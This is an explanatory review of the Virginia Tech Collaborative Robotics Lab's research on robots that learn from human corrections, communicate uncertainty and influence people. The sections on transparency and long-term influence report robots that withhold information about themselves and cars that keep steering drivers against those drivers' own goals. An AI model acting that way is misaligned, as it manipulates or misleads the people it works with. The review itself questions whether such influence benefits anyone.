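Nine people tried the grocery task with two real arms, five times each. The robot had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections, compared with 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing. A third method, which used only the final path, scored 53% and had to wait until the corrections ended. In an online study with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was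 one robot to correct, but much less informative with two.

The gain therefore seems to matter most when people can't fix everything at once. Li and colleagues told participants which objective to teach and measured whether the robot identified it, rather than whether people had to push less. Choosing between three known objectives is also much easier than working out what someone wants from scratch.

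## Virginia Tech: the Collaborative Robotics Lab

Losey has run the Collaborative Robotics Lab since moving to Virginia Tech. According to Virginia Tech's *Collaborative Robotics Lab*, the lab's goal is to build robots that can understand the people they work with and be understood by them.

In late November 2026, the Collaborative Robotics Lab's *People* page listed five doctoral students, three master's students and seven undergraduates. Of the five students who had completed doctorates there, two went to Fujitsu and the others to Apple, Boeing and Foundation. A former postdoc became an assistant professor at California State University, Northridge.

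### Starting from the teacher

Losey (2025) reviews the lab's first five years in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*. He argues that most researchers try to improve robot learning by building better algorithms, but that how people teach matters just as much. People give robots few examples, and these are often worse than the behaviour they want the robot to learn. He groups the lab's work on this problem under control, representation and communication.

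"Learning as control" means analysing a robot's learning as engineers would analyse a moving machine. Suppose the robot has a single weight to learn, and the error is the gap between its present value and the right one. Standard training computes a loss, which measures how badly the robot matches the teacher's examples, and changes the error by

new error = old error − α × slope of the loss

where α is the learning rate. The error gets smaller whenever

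α × slope² < 2 × old error × slope

If the error is 2 and α is 0.5, a slope of 1 reduces the error to 1.5. A slope of 10 overshoots and leaves an error of −3, which is worse. The robot can't check this condition because it doesn't have the right weight. Losey uses the condition as a guide for designing the loss, so that learning still moves the weight in the right direction when the examples are noisy.

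"Learning as representation" gives the person and the robot compact models of each other. It includes the latent actions from Stanford. In later work, people use words and physical markers to point out which objects matter, so that a robot learning to make coffee focuses on the cup, not the clutter around it. "Learning as communication" covers ways of showing teachers what the robot has and hasn't learned.

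Losey also concluded from the lab's applied work that better hardware can reduce how much a robot needs to learn. His group built the Kiri-Spoon for people who need help eating. A pattern of cuts lets the utensil close into a bowl around the food, making it easier to pick up and harder to spill. The lab has also built prototype robots that find and cut meat alongside human workers. The lab's grippers, which combine rigid fingers with soft adhesives, have lifted objects ranging from a 2-milligram piece of lead to a 2-kilogram stack of paper.

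### Learning from demonstrations, corrections and rankings

The Berkeley robot learned only from pushes, and only about features engineers had given it. Mehta and Losey (2022) tried to remove both limits in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. For example, someone teaching a robot to attach a chair leg might guide the arm through the whole task, then correct the angle of the leg, and later rank a few of the robot's attempts.

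Their method turns all three kinds of feedback into comparisons. When someone demonstrates a path, the computer makes smoothly altered copies and assumes that the person would like these less. It treats a correction as better than the movement it replaced, and also as better than altered copies of the correction. A ranking is already a comparison. A neural network then learns to score paths so that the preferred one is likely to win:

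probability that path A is better than path B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the network scores a demonstration 1 and an altered copy 0, the probability is 73%. A gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

The robot trains three of these networks. If they rank two paths differently, the robot can show the person both and ask which is better. It then calculates the best path directly, because learning by trial and error would be slow and possibly dangerous next to a person.

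The method assumes that people's movements are better than the altered copies. This is reasonable for a careful demonstration, but if someone's hand shakes or they take a detour, some of the copies may be better.

Fifteen people tried the method on a real arm, five teaching each of three tasks. They gave six inputs to this method and six to each of three others that also learned without predefined features. The unified method had significantly lower regret than all three when the task was to keep the arm away from the user. When the task was to carry a cup low over a table, or to scoop and pour, it beat two of them but not behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to copy the teacher's actions. Participants rated the unified method the best learner, but no easier to teach.

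In this study, people gave the unified method two inputs for each of three kinds of feedback, while behaviour cloning received six demonstrations. The mix of feedback could therefore explain part of the difference. A simulation supports this explanation, since the unified method, given six inputs each time, did better with all three kinds than with any one or two.

Mehta and Losey also compared the unified method with two older methods that use features, with simulated people teaching a real arm. When the robot had every relevant feature, the older methods did as well or better, and both did better at keeping a cup upright. With one feature missing, the unified method beat both on two of the three tasks. With no features, it beat both on all three, even though one of the older methods received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. Features still seem worth using when engineers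 can predict what people will care about.

### Letting people feel what the robot has learned

*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) presents soft plastic pouches that wrap around a robot arm where a person holds it to guide it. The pouches inflate when the robot is uncertain about what to do and deflate when it is confident. The person can feel which parts of the task to show again, without looking away from the arm to check a screen.

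To measure this confidence, the robot trains several control policies (rules for choosing its next movement) on the same examples, as Losey explains in his overview. The pouches deflate when the policies output similar movements and inflate when the outputs differ.

The researchers first tested whether people could feel the signals. In one experiment, participants compared pairs of pressures on a covered pipe while wearing hearing protection, so they had to rely on touch. They could distinguish pressures that differed by about 11.4%. In another test, people identified signals from several separately inflated pouches with 94.5% accuracy.

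People then used the display while teaching a robot. They spent less time teaching and gave better demonstrations than with feedback on a screen, and they preferred the display. They also taught better when all the signals were in the small area they were already holding than when the pouches were spread along the arm.

The signal shows whether the policies agree, not whether they are right. If every demonstration contains the same mistake, the policies may all learn it, and the pouches will stay flat.

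Inflation also has a fixed meaning in this design. In later projects the lab let the robot adapt its signals to the person, by looking for signals that maximise

information = uncertainty about the person's next action − uncertainty about that action for someone who knows what the robot has learned

Suppose a robot is equally likely to need help with grasping or with pouring. If the person picks one at random to demonstrate, their choice has one bit of uncertainty whether or not we know what the robot has learned, so the information is zero. If a signal leads the person to demonstrate whichever skill the robot lacks, knowing what the robot has learned removes that uncertainty, and the information is one bit. The robot can try to increase this information without knowing what the person is trying to teach.

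### When withholding information helps

These displays are based on the assumption that people benefit from knowing more about a robot. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) asked whether this is always true, even when the person and the robot share the same reward. In Losey's earlier work on trust, by contrast, the robot could mislead a person because their objectives differed.

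The person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused" (more limited in what it can do). A transparent robot's actions reveal which type it is, while an opaque robot's actions leave the person with the same belief whichever type it is.

In one example, the team moves along a line from 0 to 2 and has five steps to reach a block. The block at 0 is worth 1 point and the block at 2 is worth 2 points. At each step, the person can move the team by 0.2 in either direction or stay still, and the robot moves it by 0.1. The confused robot can only move left. The team starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

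A capable robot could help reach the far block, since 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.1. But the person changes their belief only gradually and may not be convinced before time runs out. The best policy the researchers found is for both types of robot to go left and take the certain point, so the robot's choice doesn't show which type it is.

This result depends on the person learning slowly. Suppose one movement were enough to identify the robot, and the person began by moving right. With a capable robot the team would be at 0.9 and could still reach the far block. With a confused one it would be at 0.7 and could still get back to the near block. The average reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is better than 1.

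The researchers' simulations showed more generally that opaque behaviour was optimal more often when people learned slowly or the interaction was short. In very short interactions, it was sometimes optimal even when the person learned as fast as possible.

They then tested both kinds of robot with people. Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time, and earned more reward overall with the opaque robot. In the second study, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. They correctly identified the robot's type 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, about chance, when it was opaque. They also scored higher with the opaque robot. Neither group clearly preferred one kind.

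Consistency may explain the tower scores better than secrecy does. The opaque robot chose the same blocks whichever type it was, so people could more easily match its choices. A matching pair earned 0.5 points and a mismatch lost 0.5, while a tall block added only 0.1. The transparent robot also had to reveal its type through its choice of blocks. A light or a short message could have given people the same information without using up one of the team's moves.

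### Keeping influence over time

The Stanford air hockey robot learned to steer artificial opponents from one round to the next. People are harder to steer for long, because they learn what the robot is doing. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot could keep its influence. They define influence as robot behaviour that changes what a person does and earns the robot more reward.

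They first tested an existing method with a simulated car that tried to slow other drivers down. Forty-five people chose their responses online, and another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times. At first they tended to give way, but by the end the online participants passed it more often and the drivers got further along the road. The drivers had already practised until they reached expert scores, so they had probably learned about the car rather than just improved at the game. The car kept planning as if people would always respond the same way.

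The new framework also models how people's responses change. A driver has a current strategy, such as driving defensively, and a rule for changing it:

next strategy = f(situation, both players' actions, current strategy, current rule)

next rule = g(situation, both players' actions, current rule)

Earlier methods left out the second equation or kept the rule fixed. One simulated driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings. A car that ignores this will keep merging until merging no longer works, while one that models it can merge less often and influence the driver for longer. The robot cannot observe the strategy or the rule, so it estimates probabilities for both from what the person does. It then plans to maximize its reward over the whole series of meetings.

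Solving this exactly is often too slow, so the researchers tried a simpler version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while the drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two control methods. The new method gave the drone a bonus for keeping people guessing:

objective = task reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about the robot's objective

Here λ sets the size of the bonus. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way only at close range and giving way from farther away. It spent significantly less time backing away than a drone that always gave way at the same distance.

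A fuller version then controlled a simulated car. Twenty people met it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, and did the same with two other cars, one using the older method and one using that method with random noise added to its movements. The new car held them back more than either of the others did. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants found the new car the hardest to predict and felt that they had to change their driving more.

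The main argument for building such robots is that robots will influence people anyway. Drivers may learn to push past a car that always gives way. Sagheb and colleagues also warn that cars that keep merging in front of drivers could make those drivers more aggressive, so they want designers to plan for these effects. Slowing down a reckless driver could also protect everyone, including that driver.

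But their definition of influence doesn't require the person to benefit. In the driving studies, the car earned reward for slowing participants down, while participants earned points for making progress. People who learned to get past the older car were pursuing their own goal, and the new method made this harder. The final survey covered whether the car was predictable and whether participants had changed their driving, but not whether they found its behaviour acceptable. The results show that a robot can keep influencing people, but they are weak evidence that people would be better off.

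Withholding information in the tower task is easier to defend, because the person shared the reward and scored higher. But someone who never learns what the robot can do will be less prepared for the next task. This is consistent with the simulations, where transparency was more often optimal in longer interactions.

In his overview, Losey describes influence as a way to guide people towards behaviour a robot knows how to respond to, such as safe driving. He does not discuss AI risk, safety policy or regulation there.

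### Turning corrections into reusable skills

Some of the lab's newest robots use language models, and people can correct them in words. Given the instruction "toast food", a model can identify the first step as opening the toaster oven. The robot then needs a skill, a short program that turns this step into arm movements. If it has no suitable skill and cannot generate one, it fails. Someone can tell it "no, you need to rotate more", but that advice may help only with that oven's door.

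*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system meant to get more out of such corrections. When someone interrupts the robot, a language model rewrites their advice in more general terms and stores it with the action and objects involved. If someone complains that the arm hit the table, the model may also store a general rule about staying at a safe height. When a step succeeds, the model turns the working code into a template by replacing fixed numbers, such as a handle's position, with placeholders.

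Before each new step, MEMO searches this collection, called a skillbook, for useful entries:

relevance = (λ₁ × similarity of actions + λ₂ × similarity of objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The two λs set how much each similarity counts. Suppose they are equal and the robot has to open a cabinet. A note about opening a fridge might score 1 for the action and 0.4 for the object, giving a relevance of 0.7. The robot refers to the most relevant notes when it writes new code.

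As the skillbook grows, notes about the same action start to repeat or contradict each other. MEMO therefore groups related notes between tasks and has the language model condense them. It drops advice that conflicts with code that has already worked.

To build the skillbook, 20 people gave 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. MEMO then attempted five new simulated tasks with no further feedback and succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% without the condensing step. On the task of pouring from a can, condensing raised the success rate from 40% to 100% because it removed irrelevant notes that the robot had been retrieving.

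The same skillbook also helped a real robot arm with these five tasks. This time people could give up to five corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts, with an average of 1.5 corrections. Without condensing, it succeeded in 21, with an average of 2.2 corrections, so condensing mainly reduced how much people had to help. A version of an earlier system that recalls past corrections but has no code templates succeeded in 15 attempts, with an average of 2.8 corrections. π0.5, a large model that controls the robot's movements directly, succeeded in only three attempts despite training on demonstrations of the tasks, but it received no corrections.

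Some of the new tasks were close to the old ones. The skillbook already had advice about opening a bottle when the robot had to close one, and about putting food in a microwave when it had to use an oven. The researchers also attached visual markers to parts such as the cabinet handle so that the real robot could locate them. MEMO can clearly carry lessons between related tasks, but these tests don't show how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The lab has since returned to physical teaching as well. Virginia Tech lists a 2026 paper by Christie, Jain and Losey, *Show and Tell*, that combines corrections in words with physical demonstrations.
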